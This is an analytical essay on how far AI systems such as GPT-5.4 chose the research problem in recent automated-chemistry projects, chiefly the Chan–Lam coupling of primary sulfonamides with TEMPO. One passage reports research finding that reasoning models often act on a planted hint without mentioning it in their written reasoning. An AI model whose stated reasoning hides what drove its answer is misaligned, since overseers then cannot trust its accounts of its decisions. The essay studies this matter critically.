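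Unlike the earlier closed-loop searches, this one could be expanded after it started. In its notes after each round, GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list. It could not add them itself, but the team often did. There were so many suggestions that the team asked GPT-5 to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best recipes. Some, such as ribose, were also central to the record-holding recipe, which the team had not yet shown to the model.

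Before the fourth round, people also improved the lysate and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and showed it the paper with the record recipe. Performance then jumped, but because the changes came together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Ginkgo's standard protocol also used less lysate and DNA than the record recipe, and these two ingredients had made up over 90% of that recipe's cost. All six of the top recipes contain the same reduced amounts, so part of the saving seems to come from the protocol rather than from GPT-5's choice of ingredients.

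The team also tried different ways of choosing among GPT-5's designs. In the first three rounds, another language model graded them in the role of a senior scientist. The team used no grading in the next two rounds and a scoring guide written by human experts in the last. High grades were not clearly associated with better recipes, and costs fell even in the ungraded rounds. A laboratory that can run thousands of recipes can choose among them by their measured results. Grading matters more when a project has thousands of proposals and can test only a few, as in the Chan–Lam work.

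Smith and colleagues describe their subject as "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for solving puzzles within an accepted framework. The description is fair because everyone already agreed that the protein should be cheaper, and the score measured whether it was.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, starts one step earlier, by producing its own research ideas. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how the system generates hypotheses, scores them for novelty and feasibility, and refines them by criticising its own reasoning. The system then writes and runs code for its experiments and drafts a paper.

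All of this happens in computing, where an experiment is a program and a poor idea wastes only some computer time. People also gave the system a template of working machine-learning code on a set topic, and its ideas were mostly ways to change or extend that template. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes automating a research process in this way from "genuine conceptual discovery". *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, counts the AI Scientist among systems that still work under human supervision.

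### Which levels had passed to machines

The six levels of choice come from chemistry, so some need different names for the other projects. In the table, "process" replaces "reaction class" and means whatever the researchers are trying to change, such as phagocytosis. "Material" replaces "substrate class" and means what they test it on, such as a type of cell.

| System and task | Area | Reaction class or process | Aim | Substrate class or material | Hypothesis | Experimental design |
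|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist: two couplings | People | People | People | System, from a plate that people filled | None needed | System |
| ChemCrow: making a target molecule | People | System | People | System | None needed | System |
| Co-Scientist: untried leukaemia drugs | People | System | People | Both | System; experts chose which to test | Mostly people |
| Robin: macular degeneration | People | System | People | Both | System | Both |
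| GPT-5 and Ginkgo: cheaper protein | People | People | People | People | System | System, within fixed rules |
| AI Scientist: machine learning | People | People | Both | People | System | System |

People chose the research area in every row of the table, and they chose the aim in every project that used a laboratory. The AI Scientist had some choice of aim, since it could decide what to try to improve within its template.

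The description is wrong for hypotheses. Nobody told Robin to look at phagocytosis, and nobody told Co-Scientist to try KIRA6 or to think about phage tails. Goals also differ in how much of the answer they contain. The ALS request specified a type of chemical change and a part of the cell, while Robin's user typed in only the name of a disease. Both count as "given a goal", but Robin had far more left to decide.

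The table also makes ChemCrow look more independent than it was. When a person names a molecule to make, the reaction and starting materials are means to that end, and the agent can often take them from published work. Choosing a reaction because it needs improving, or choosing the molecules on which it fails, is a different kind of decision. Before March 2026, none of the six had chosen a family of molecules because a known reaction worked poorly on it and then tested a remedy in a laboratory.

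## March 2026: what the prompts fixed and what they left open

Neither OpenAI nor Molecule.one has published the prompt that started the Chan–Lam project on 4 March 2026, so the only evidence of what it fixed is the two companies' later accounts. The companies agree that people wrote the prompts, but their accounts differ on whether the prompts had already fixed the reaction class.

### How the companies described the goal

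Molecule.one presents the project on its home page as a first for organic chemistry, saying that an AI worked on "an open-ended scientific problem" and "picked the research area". Someone who reads only this page could reasonably conclude that the AI was free to choose from all of organic chemistry.

Near the top of its announcement, OpenAI described the goal as improving "one of several important reaction classes", which leaves open which class to choose from some list. In the next paragraph, it said GPT-5.4 started from "the open-ended goal of improving Chan–Lam coupling for process chemistry", which fixes the class. Process chemists adapt reactions for manufacturing, so they care more about cost, waste and leftover metal than a chemist who needs a few milligrams of a compound to test.

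Two weeks later, Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, gave an account that matches OpenAI's second description. He wrote that "we set the goal", which was to improve Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. He was contrasting the project with earlier ones in which a model chose from "a fixed menu of additives or conditions". The contrast is fair, since the system could propose TEMPO without anyone listing it first, but the lack of a menu has no bearing on who chose the reaction.

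Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, divided the work differently in an interview for the trade magazine article *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026). He said that scientists using Maria wrote the prompts and that GPT-5.4 "proposed the research topic: primary sulfonamide Chan-Lam coupling". That topic names a reaction and a narrower problem within it. If the prompt contained "Chan–Lam coupling" and the model added "primary sulfonamide", the model proposed the topic, but half of it came from the prompt. The "research area" on the home page may refer to the same combination. This is an inference, but it would make the home page consistent with what Byrski and the company's project lead have said.

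Some early readers took the claim further. Two days after the announcement, 听雨 (2026) wrote in *GPT发AI原创新成果了*, for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that the team had set a very open goal and let the system work out both which reaction to improve and how to improve it. The part about how to improve it is roughly right. OpenAI's first description supports the claim that the system chose the reaction, but only from a list, and its second description contradicts that claim.

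Rzymkowski and colleagues wrote the preprint as an ordinary chemistry paper, so it doesn't help settle who chose the research problem. They say they "revisited the role of TEMPO" and that they chose primary sulfonamides because these are common in medicines, without mentioning that a model made the choice. Byrski told Buntz that people wrote the manuscript, so its "we" refers to the human authors.

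### A prompt with two blanks

The most precise evidence is the general form of the prompts, given in the preamble to OpenAI's reasoning trace. Each was a request for GPT-5.4 to consider whether some "high level strategy X" could usefully "improve reaction class Y". (This X is not the set of allowed recipes in a closed-loop search.) The preamble's only example is increasing the substrate scope of Chan–Lam coupling, which is the range of molecules the reaction works on.

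The Chan–Lam template thus had one more blank than Robin's, and according to Jastrzębski, Molecule.one's chemists prompted the model with the finished directions. A chemist using a prompt of this form asks the model whether a strategy suits a reaction, not which reaction most needs improving. Suppose a chemist enters "replace the solvent with water" and "amide formation". The model can reply that water would ruin the reaction, or it can find a group of amides for which water might work. If it replied that chemists should work on ester formation instead, it would not be answering the request.

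The wording of the strategy also affects how much credit the system deserves for choosing sulfonamides. A model asked to "increase the substrate scope" is in effect asked to look for molecules on which the reaction fails, though it still decides which ones. "Improve the reaction for process chemistry" is looser, because a model could propose a cheaper catalyst or a safer solvent and still use only molecules on which the reaction already works.

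The trace fits the looser instruction better. It opens with the aim of developing a Chan–Lam method suited to manufacturing, with less copper, no added ligand (a molecule that binds the metal and adjusts its reactivity) and air as the oxidant. The first plan used ordinary amines, and GPT-5.4 moved to sulfonamides only later in that phase. So the example in the preamble was probably not the prompt behind OAI-M1-03, or not all of it. If this inference is right, it strengthens the case that the system chose the problem, because nobody had told it to look for a difficult family of molecules.

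The full prompts would show whether it is right, but they are not in any document the companies released. OpenAI's trace has the general form, the one example and a one-sentence paraphrase of each of the two steering prompts that opened the later phases. The supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues consists of laboratory procedures, tables of conditions and spectra. They withheld their method for estimating yields as confidential, and Byrski told Buntz there was no plan to release the raw reaction data. The grading instructions and the list of reaction classes are also unpublished.

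This gap is serious because Csikszentmihalyi's objection to Simon's software also applies here, and outsiders have only a summary of what people supplied, written by the companies making the claim.

### Three ways the system could have arrived at Chan–Lam coupling

#### An open choice from all of chemistry

Only the home page supports the idea that the system chose Chan–Lam coupling freely, and only if "research area" there means the reaction class. A free choice would have required GPT-5.4 to compare Chan–Lam coupling with other kinds of reaction and find it more promising, but the trace contains no such comparison. The title of the trace's first phase already names Chan–Lam coupling, and the model mentions electrochemical, nickel-based and light-driven methods only as methods related to that reaction, before setting them aside.

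This evidence is weaker because the trace is incomplete. OpenAI rewrote it, and Jastrzębski calls the published version abridged, so an editor could have cut an earlier stage in which the model surveyed the field. But in that case, the preamble and Jastrzębski's statement that "we" set the goal would also be misleading.

The equipment had also narrowed the options. Maria Lab mixes tiny volumes of liquid in plastic plates, so a system connected to it could not have baked inorganic powders, as A-Lab did, or studied yeast. People had also decided long before March that an AI should make a discovery in this laboratory. In *The race to build the AI scientist*, an interview with the Polish news site XYZ, Byrski says a company plan from June 2024 scheduled the AI's first discovery for the first quarter of 2026.

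#### A reaction that people assigned

There is good evidence that people gave the system the Chan–Lam coupling. OpenAI's second description and Jastrzębski's account both include it in the goal, and the trace begins with it. The two companies made these statements separately, and Molecule.one had no commercial reason to understate its system's freedom.

This explanation leaves out the phrase "one of several important reaction classes". It also makes the form of the prompt odd, because a template needs a blank for the reaction class only if the class will change.

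#### A list that people wrote

OpenAI's two descriptions could both be true if the chemists had a list of reaction classes and entered them one at a time, with GPT-5.4 writing proposals on each. The project would then have covered several classes, but each run of the model only one. Byrski told XYZ that the system had evaluated "four hypotheses addressing different scientific problems", which fits this explanation, although all four problems could still lie within Chan–Lam chemistry. The companies have reported how the other three proposals fared in the laboratory, but not which reactions they were about.

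The documents therefore best support the view that there was a list of reaction classes that included Chan–Lam coupling. Both companies have clearly documented that GPT-5.4 began the run behind OAI-M1-03 with this reaction already specified. The evidence for other classes on the list is mainly OpenAI's use of the word "several". How Chan–Lam coupling was selected over the others is undocumented, and the answer could change who deserves credit for the choice.

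Suppose the list had three classes and GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 proposals on each. If the software ranked all 3,000 together and 18 of the top 20 were about Chan–Lam coupling, the ranking would in effect have picked the class, even though nobody had prompted the system to make that choice. If the software passed on the best seven from each class, the chemists would have had to compare the classes themselves. Or the chemists might have looked at some early results, settled on Chan–Lam coupling and stopped prompting for anything else. The published accounts are compatible with all three procedures. Even in the first, which gives the system the largest role, it could pick only from classes that people had thought of.

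### From thousands of proposals to four

GPT-5.4 worked inside what OpenAI calls a harness, software that sends prompts to a model, collects its answers and passes them to the next step. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different proposal each time. The harness ran its prompts many times and collected thousands of proposals, far more than anyone could test.

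The laboratory had the capacity to test only a small fraction of the proposals. OAI-M1-03 took 10,080 reactions, and Maria Lab can run 12,000 a week, according to Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships*, a page for prospective clients. At that rate, a thousand proposals of the same size would take 840 weeks, or about 16 years.

GPT-5.4 made the first cut by ranking the ideas according to the chemists' grading prompts. OpenAI's trace includes only two of the criteria, tractability and novelty. An idea is tractable if the available equipment can test it with a clear result. Published precedents make an idea look more workable but less novel, so a ranking that rewards both criteria should favour an idea one step away from known work, such as an untried remedy for a documented weakness. The coupling of primary sulfonamides fits that description well. The weights the chemists gave each criterion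 are unpublished, so it is unclear how far the grading prompts steered the system towards this kind of problem.

Because the problem had to be tractable, the laboratory's limits also affected the choice. Jastrzębski points out that the model took account of dosing, solubility and what the instruments could measure, and dropped some plausible directions because they would have been awkward to run or hard to interpret. Most of the plans in the trace have a first round of 5,000 reactions, combining 50 boronic acids with 10 coupling partners under 10 sets of conditions, and a second round of 4,800. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have arrived at the same totals so often by chance, so people had probably specified the size of each round.

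Chemists then chose a few proposals from the short list to continue at the end of each of the three phases, and added suggestions for the next phase. After the first phase, they asked the model to keep its choice of substrates and look for different reaction conditions. After the second, they asked it to keep the plan and refine the details. At the end, they chose four proposals for the laboratory.

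The chemists could choose only from the proposals that the ranking had selected. If they read 30 proposals out of a hypothetical 3,000, the ranking would have discarded 99% of the ideas before any person saw them. The system could not start an experiment on a proposal that the chemists had turned down.

The Ginkgo project had already given reason to doubt a language model's grades. It is hard to tell how good the ranking was in the Chan–Lam project, because all four tested proposals came from the top of the ranking and had also passed the chemists' review. Separating the ranking's contribution from the chemists' would require testing a few proposals that ranked low or that the chemists had rejected, and neither company has reported doing so.

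### Limits set for safety

OpenAI also restricted the choice of problem for safety reasons. A system that can plan and run reactions could in principle help someone make a poison, and the announcement describes how the companies guarded against this. "We deliberately scoped this work to a legitimate medicinal-chemistry problem," OpenAI wrote, defining the problem as improving a known coupling reaction used to make drug-like molecules. The experiments involved no toxins, chemical weapons or requests to design harmful compounds.

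This passage is some of the clearest evidence on who chose the area. If "research area" on Molecule.one's home page means medicinal chemistry, the two companies contradict each other, and OpenAI's account is more specific. The passage also refers to a single "known coupling reaction", which may mean that people had chosen the reaction class at the outset. But OpenAI wrote it after the project ended, when everyone knew which reaction the project had been about, so the wording is weaker evidence on who chose the class than on who chose the area.

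The announcement lists several other safeguards. GPT-5.4 had already gone through evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its developers had designed the system to refuse requests focused on harmful uses. OpenAI also counts the chemists' role as a safeguard, since they selected the proposals for the laboratory, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

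The chemists were selecting the most promising chemistry, but they could also stop a dangerous experiment. Their veto protected the laboratory better than it could protect against dangerous information, because GPT-5.4 wrote its proposals before any chemist read them, and the chemists never read most of them. For the unread proposals, the safeguards were the narrow prompts and the model's own refusals. If the system had been free to pick any problem in chemistry, only the refusals would have remained. OpenAI recommends keeping this restriction in similar work, and advises researchers to "choose a problem space with clear scientific value" and combine it with expert oversight.

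### What "near-autonomous" means

OpenAI uses "near-autonomous" to mean that the model proposed the key research ideas, while the chemists provided "high-level steering and judgment", corrected experimental details, helped prepare the reagents and repeated the most important reactions by hand. The largest correction was ruling out one solvent. OpenAI adds that the work "does not show that AI can independently run a chemistry research program" from beginning to end, and that human judgment remained essential.

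Byrski told XYZ that the project had achieved the highest level of AI autonomy in science so far, "without a critical role for humans". That phrase is hard to defend as a description of the whole project, though he may have meant that no person supplied the central idea, and OpenAI agrees with that. The leading plan at the end of the first phase did not include TEMPO or any other added oxidant, and GPT-5.4 turned to oxidants after the chemists had asked for different conditions. Byrski also told Buntz that scientists wrote the prompts and that people gave the final go-ahead for the experiments. In the XYZ interview, he described the project as a demonstration of a product that Molecule.one can sell. The company was preparing to raise money in the United States at the time.

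Even in OpenAI's careful sense, the term is a poor guide to who chose the problem, because it describes how much of the work people did, not which decisions they made. The University of Liverpool's mobile robot ran for days with little help, but it made no decisions above the level of the recipe. GPT-5.4 needed more help from people than that robot did during its search, but it made higher-level decisions.

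The table applies the six levels of choice to the project and adds the separate decision about which proposals to test.

| Level | What the project settled on | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Reactions for making drug molecules | People | OpenAI says it scoped the work deliberately; Maria Lab can run only certain kinds of chemistry |
| Reaction class | Chan–Lam coupling | People named it in the prompt; how it came out ahead of other classes is unknown | Jastrzębski's account; OpenAI's second description; the opening of the trace |
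| Aim | A better reaction for manufacturing | People, with the system filling in targets such as less copper | The same three sources |
| Substrate class | Primary sulfonamides | System; chemists then told it to keep them | The trace; OpenAI's announcement; Byrski's interview with Buntz |
| Hypothesis | Mild oxidants such as TEMPO would help | System, after chemists had asked for different conditions | The trace; Byrski's interview with Buntz |
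| Experimental design | Two rounds of about 5,000 reactions | System, with corrections by people, who probably also set the size | OpenAI's announcement; the size is an inference from the trace |
| Which proposals to test | Four, including OAI-M1-03 | Both: GPT-5.4 ranked them by people's criteria, and chemists chose from the top | OpenAI's announcement; the preamble to the trace |

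## The first phase: how the system settled on primary sulfonamides

Almost all the evidence on how GPT-5.4 arrived at primary sulfonamides is in the reasoning trace that OpenAI published for OAI-M1-03. In the first phase, which takes up about two and a half of the trace's 15 pages, GPT-5.4 starts with solvents, moves on to a by-product of the reaction, plans an experiment with ordinary amines, and then replaces the amines with sulfonamides.

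### What the trace can and cannot show

OpenAI published a 9,574-word "rewritten summary" of GPT-5.4's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before it answers, but not the original text. Neither company has explained how much OpenAI removed, or whether a person or a model did the rewriting. An editor who already knew the outcome could easily have turned a vague remark into a clear reason. Still, the summary includes abandoned ideas, an early rejection of sulfonamides, and reasoning that Jastrzębski himself finds "sometimes unclear or simplistic".

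The unedited text would have limits too, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is B. Models often give the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mention it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Written reasoning tends to be a better guide when the model cannot do the task without it, according to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Planning 5,000 reactions from several published studies is probably such a task, so GPT-5.4's original text may have reflected its decisions fairly well.

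*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone using a trace as evidence check whether it represents the model's decision process. A connection between the two is more plausible if a targeted change reliably alters the answer. A tester could hide one chemistry paper from GPT-5.4 and rerun the first phase many times. If the model still chose primary sulfonamides just as often, that paper was not the reason. Neither company has reported such a test, and outsiders cannot run one without the prompts and the harness.

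These doubts affect GPT-5.4's reasons more than its plans. The first plan in the trace uses amines and the next uses sulfonamides, so the model did change its substrate class. Readers can check the facts behind its reasons, and the trace's figures from the main paper GPT-5.4 relied on are correct.

The trace also covers only one successful proposal out of thousands, so it doesn't show how often the model settled on primary sulfonamides. Suppose the harness ran the Chan–Lam prompt 1,000 times. If 600 runs ended with primary sulfonamides, the model had a strong tendency to choose them, and almost any way of selecting proposals would have kept some. The choice depended much more on the ranking and the chemists if only five runs ended there.

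### From green solvents to boric acid

For manufacturing, GPT-5.4 initially aimed to combine low copper with a solvent that was either water-based or slow to evaporate. Its list of the starting materials most likely to cause trouble included electron-poor boronic acids and amines attached to carbon chains, but not primary sulfonamides.

The first candidate was a deep eutectic solvent, a mixture that melts at a much lower temperature than its ingredients do separately. Cicco and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the coupling works with copper acetate in a mixture of choline acetate and urea, at room temperature in air and without an added ligand. They could also recycle the solvent. But the method needed 20 mol% copper, a strong base and careful drying, and it gave only moderate yields with several of the amines. GPT-5.4 concluded that a green solvent was not enough. It changed the target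 to a coupling that used little copper and no base, and kept the choline mixture as one of the solvents to test.

A computational study then suggested a way to do without the base. When copper takes the carbon group from a boronic acid, boric acid is left over. The calculations indicated that this by-product might stabilise the copper intermediates and help the reaction along. The calculated energy barrier was 26.4 kilocalories per mole for the transfer and 25.4 for the later bond-forming stage, so the transfer looked like the harder step. GPT-5.4 proposed adding extra boric acid. It also noted that this could fail because boric acid might make the amine less reactive, change how well the copper dissolves, or help in only one solvent.

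GPT-5.4 rejected several other ideas. It searched for evidence that cheap amino acids such as glycine could serve as ligands and found too little. It put aside propylene carbonate, a slow-evaporating solvent, because it had found no direct precedent, and sulfonamides because they "seem likely to complicate product assignment", the task of working out which molecule produced a given signal in the analysis. Propylene carbonate and sulfonamides both returned later in the same phase.

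The first full plan combined 50 boronic acids with 10 ordinary amines, some easy to couple and some difficult. It compared reactions with and without boric acid, in both aqueous and choline-based solvents. A second round would reduce the copper from about 5 mol% to 0.25 mol%. GPT-5.4 defined success as broad activity with at most 1–2 mol% copper and no strong base, rather than the highest yield on easy molecules.

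### The change to sulfonamides

GPT-5.4 then found a weakness in its plan. Chemists already had base-free Chan–Lam methods for amines, so another would add little, even if it worked. Primary sulfonamides offered "a sharper target". The main support for this was the study by Gandhi and colleagues, with its 19 earlier examples and 3,904 new reactions. GPT-5.4 concluded from their results that these molecules are weak partners whose behaviour varies greatly from one to the next, and that they can couple twice.

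Double coupling now became an advantage, because a mass spectrometer can easily distinguish the single product from the double product, which let the laboratory measure how selective each recipe was. Attaching a phenyl group from a boronic acid, for example, replaces one hydrogen and adds a net 76 units of molecular mass. Benzenesulfonamide has a mass of 157, its single product 233 and its double product 309.

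The trace contains no explanation of the earlier worry about product assignment, which probably concerned sulfonamides with a second reactive nitrogen. Sulfanilamide, for example, has a sulfonamide group at one end and an amine at the other. Adding a phenyl group to either nitrogen gives a product of mass 248, so mass alone cannot show where the group attached. The last plan of the phase excludes molecules with extra nitrogen–hydrogen sites, which removes this ambiguity.

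However, the difference in mass is a weak reason to prefer sulfonamides. Primary amines also have two hydrogens on the nitrogen, and their single and double products differ in mass by the same amount. The difference resolves the objection to sulfonamides but gives them no advantage over the amines they replaced. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on how little chemists had published about the reaction.

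GPT-5.4 also considered replacing the other partner, the boronic acids, with salts called potassium aryltrifluoroborates. These salts first have to react with water, and some dissolve poorly. Either problem could have obscured the effect of boric acid, so GPT-5.4 kept the boronic acids.

The new substrates affected the rest of the plan. A sulfonamide usually has to lose a hydrogen before it couples, and boric acid cannot help if this loss is the slow step. Gandhi and colleagues had reported good results with caesium fluoride as the base, so GPT-5.4 added fluoride to the experiment, and avoiding base became less of a priority.

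| | Plan with ordinary amines | First plan with sulfonamides | Plan at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners for 50 boronic acids | 10 amines | 10 primary sulfonamides | 10 primary sulfonamides |
| Main question | Does boric acid help when there is little copper and no base? | Do boric acid and caesium fluoride help, alone or together? | Do boric acid and fluoride work better together, and can cheaper potassium fluoride replace caesium fluoride? |
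| Greener solvent | Choline acetate and urea | Propylene carbonate and water | Propylene carbonate and water |
| Copper | Several loadings, later down to 0.25 mol% | Down to 0.25 mol% in the second round | 1 mol%, compared with three recipes at 20 mol% |

The choline mixture was dropped after the change because the evidence for it was not specific to sulfonamides, and because it was a thick liquid that would have made the results harder to interpret. The last plan also had a second round to test 300 selected pairs under 16 conditions. Half of the conditions used more sulfonamide than boronic acid, to see whether a shortage of boronic acid would prevent double coupling.

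### What Gandhi and colleagues had already solved

Abigail Doyle's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out the study behind the change with chemists at Johnson & Johnson. They set out to find one recipe that would work for most primary sulfonamides and to predict the best recipe for each of the others.

The team calculated numerical properties for the sulfonamides in a Johnson & Johnson collection and used them to plot the molecules on a map, with similar ones close together. The twelve sulfonamides that chemists had already used in Chan–Lam couplings were all in one corner, so they were too similar to one another. The team divided the collection into six groups, picked molecules from each, and added some from a commercial list. They used half of the resulting 44 sulfonamides to develop the method and the other half to test it.

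The main screen compared four copper catalysts, four solvents, and five bases or no base. The best solvent was 1,2-dichloroethane, which gave high yields for all 22 sulfonamides in the first group when used with potassium carbonate or potassium phosphate. At larger scale, the reaction was cleaner with potassium tert-butoxide, a strong base, in ethanol with some water under pure oxygen. This recipe worked well on nearly all of the 44. It also gave a 58% yield in the final step of making ODM-203, a compound with anti-tumour activity.

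For 16 of the first 22 sulfonamides, the highest yield came from conditions other than the most general ones, so the team trained a neural network to suggest conditions for each sulfonamide. Two molecules from the test group had yielded 0% and 18% under the general conditions, and both yielded more than 60% under conditions the network suggested.

Gandhi and colleagues concluded that they had filled "a previously outstanding gap". This weakens GPT-5.4's argument, because the 19 examples describe the field before their study, which largely settled whether primary sulfonamides can couple well. A chemist who read only that number would think the problem was still wide open. GPT-5.4 acknowledged this progress at the start of the second phase, noting that another general search for conditions "adds little".

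But the study's recommended recipe still used 20 mol% copper and a strong base, and the best solvent in the main screen was chlorinated, which manufacturers would rather avoid. GPT-5.4 pointed to the solvents and the base when it changed substrates, and its new plan tested whether a twentieth as much copper would be enough. For future work, Gandhi and colleagues had suggested studying sulfonamides that bind copper themselves and partners of varying acidity, but they had not suggested cutting the copper. GPT-5.4 combined their substrates with the manufacturing goal in its prompt and found a narrower problem that their paper had left open.

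Chemists already knew that these couplings were difficult. In *Mechanistic insight enables practical, scalable, room temperature Chan–Lam N-arylation*, Vantourout, Li and colleagues described the coupling of closely related sulfonamides as "notably unsuccessful" before presenting a copper catalyst that improved it. Gandhi and colleagues compared their method with one from the same group, led by Allan Watson. A chemist looking for a difficult Chan–Lam partner would have found several papers suggesting primary sulfonamides.

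### Does this count as choosing a problem?

None of the prompts that the companies have described mentions sulfonamides, and OpenAI states that GPT-5.4 "independently identified" them. The best evidence for this is that GPT-5.4 at first rejected sulfonamides and planned an experiment on amines instead, which it would hardly have done if a chemist had asked for work on sulfonamides. An editor could have invented this detour to exaggerate the model's independence, but would have had little reason to, since it makes the model look indecisive. GPT-5.4 considered at least one other substrate class in detail, found fault with it and gave reasons for replacing it. In the invented example of Ewa, the doctoral student working on amide formation, this corresponds to the month of reading that led her to bulky amines.

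The main objection is that the system's choice came largely from its reading. The title of the paper by Gandhi and colleagues names both the Chan–Lam coupling and primary sulfonamides. The prompt had supplied the reaction, and the paper supplied the molecules and evidence that they were difficult. This places the problem well towards the presented end of the continuum that Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi described, because other people had already formulated the question and established how to measure an answer.

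By that standard, though, many human chemists don't choose their problems either. They often start from a recent paper and look for what it left undone, and a supervisor would normally credit a student who did so with choosing the substrates. The objection does show that GPT-5.4 picked a difficulty chemists already knew about. Its contribution at this point was to choose that difficulty over others and connect it with the goal of using less copper.

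GPT-5.4's stated reasons for the change also differ from those of Rzymkowski and colleagues, who put the molecules' use in medicines first. GPT-5.4 cited the thin earlier literature and the laboratory's ability to measure the result, and medicines do not appear anywhere in the trace. These reasons support the claim that GPT-5.4 found an open and testable question, but they do not show that it considered how much the answer would matter to anyone. GPT-5.4 had probably read about the molecules' importance in drugs, because the paper by Gandhi and colleagues opens with it. OpenAI may have cut a passage about medicines from the trace, but the published evidence for the medical motive comes from people.

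GPT-5.4 had adopted sulfonamides as a better test of boric acid. It had already changed its substrates once and could have done so again in the next phase, but the chemists told it to keep the sulfonamides and look for another idea to test on them.

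## The second and third phases: how TEMPO entered the plan

The chemists asked to keep the sulfonamides but "explore different reaction conditions", as OpenAI paraphrased the request in the trace. This settled the substrate class, but the hypothesis was open again because the chemists wanted something other than boric acid and fluoride.

The request also loosened the original target, which had excluded added ligands and named air as the oxidant. GPT-5.4 began the second phase by considering ligands and added oxidants, along with other copper sources, coupling without a base, other boron compounds, electricity and light. It ruled out other boron compounds because they would change one of the coupling partners, and electricity and light because they would change the type of reaction. OpenAI's one-sentence paraphrase of the prompt does not mention oxidants, so GPT-5.4 seems to have thought of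 them itself.

### Nine plans for the same molecules

GPT-5.4 wrote nine plans in this phase. Each began with a round of the usual size, 500 pairs of substrates under ten sets of conditions. Each plan also described results that would count against its main idea. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten sets of conditions included TEMPO.

| Plan | Hypothesis | Result that would count against it | With TEMPO |
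|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ligands and oxidants | Some pairs fail because of what binds the copper, others because the copper recovers too slowly | Strong ligands slow the reaction, and oxidants add product only along with waste | 1 |
| 2. Copper salts | Acetate links copper and boron before the carbon group moves | Adding acetate does not rescue salts that lack it | 0 |
| 3. Ligands again | Ligands keep the copper in a productive form | The strongest ligands slow the reaction | 0 |
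| 4. Map of oxidants | Some oxidants restore copper, while others make radicals or destroy boronic acid | An oxidant meant to restore copper produces waste without extra product | 1 |
| 5. Diols | Diols hold back the boronic acid and so prevent double coupling | The reaction speeds up, or the yield collapses | 0 |
| 6. Two-point and three-point ligands | A ligand that grips copper at three points keeps the sulfonamide from blocking it | Three-point ligands are no better than two-point ones | 0 |
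| 7. Base and counterion | The metal ion in the base changes how the copper behaves | Changing the ion has no effect, or affects only a few substrates | 0 |
| 8. Ligands with TEMPO | Slow recovery of copper holds the reaction back, separately from any effect of ligands | TEMPO slows the reaction while another mild oxidant speeds it up | 4 |
| 9. Oxidants at low copper | For some pairs, air restores the copper too slowly | No oxidant helps | 0 |

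Ligands came up in four of the nine plans, mostly because of one precedent. *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides* covers sulfenamides, close relatives of sulfonamides that have no oxygen on the sulfur. A sulfenamide can bind copper through its sulfur and nitrogen at once, which favours a bond to the wrong atom. PyBox, a ligand that binds copper at three points, prevents this, and the new bond forms on nitrogen. GPT-5.4 raised the possibility that sulfonamides block copper in a similar way, through nitrogen and oxygen. It also noted that the sulfenamide reaction gave much less product in air than under pure oxygen, which was an early reason to test oxidants.

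The plan for copper salts had the cleanest test because each comparison would change only one ingredient, so a failure would be easy to interpret. GPT-5.4 chose three salts without acetate and planned to run each with and without added potassium acetate. If acetate holds copper and boron together while the carbon group moves, adding it should improve the reaction with all three.

Diols are molecules with two OH groups, and they bind boronic acids reversibly. GPT-5.4 reasoned that a diol might keep most of the boronic acid bound at any moment, making a sulfonamide that had already coupled less likely to couple again. But the bound form might also react faster than the free acid, or the diol might bind the copper and stop the reaction. GPT-5.4 found no direct study of the question, called the idea "falsifiable but weakly precedented", and moved on.

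The idea about bases came from Gandhi and colleagues, who had suggested that some bases work well because their metal ion changes how easily copper gives up an electron. GPT-5.4 planned to compare the carbonates and fluorides of potassium and caesium, and to repeat every test with a crown ether, a ring-shaped molecule that wraps around the metal ion and separates it from the rest of the salt. If potassium with the crown ether behaved like caesium, the difference between the two metals would probably come from solubility or from how freely the rest of the salt could react. If a difference remained even with the crown ether, it would still be plausible that the metal ion affected the copper.

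Several of these plans included a peroxide or benzoquinone, a mild organic oxidant, to check whether slow recovery of the copper was the real problem. GPT-5.4 eventually made that check the subject of its ninth plan, which was designed to test whether air can restore copper fast enough when there is no more than 1 mol% of it. The plan compared air alone with six added oxidants: benzoquinone, N-methylmorpholine N-oxide (NMO), Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and ammonium persulfate. GPT-5.4 predicted that NMO or benzoquinone would rescue the affected pairs and produce less biaryl (the waste that forms when two boronic acids couple with each other) than Oxone or persulfate.

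### TEMPO's way in and out

TEMPO can affect a copper reaction in two opposite ways. It can help restore the copper, as it does when chemists turn alcohols into aldehydes. It also captures carbon radicals, so chemists often add it to test whether a reaction depends on them. If the reaction slows, or if a compound of TEMPO and the carbon group appears, radicals are probably involved. GPT-5.4 took both effects into account when it included TEMPO in the first plan of the second phase, which described TEMPO as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". Only one of the ten conditions contained TEMPO, along with a ligand.

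In the third plan, GPT-5.4 considered restoring copper with nitroxyls, the family of compounds that includes TEMPO, but it judged the precedent in Chan–Lam coupling weak and returned to ligands. The fourth plan included TEMPO among seven oxidants, but the follow-up experiment would have continued only with benzoquinone, the best peroxide and the best inorganic oxidant. As written, the plan would have excluded TEMPO from the follow-up even if it had performed best.

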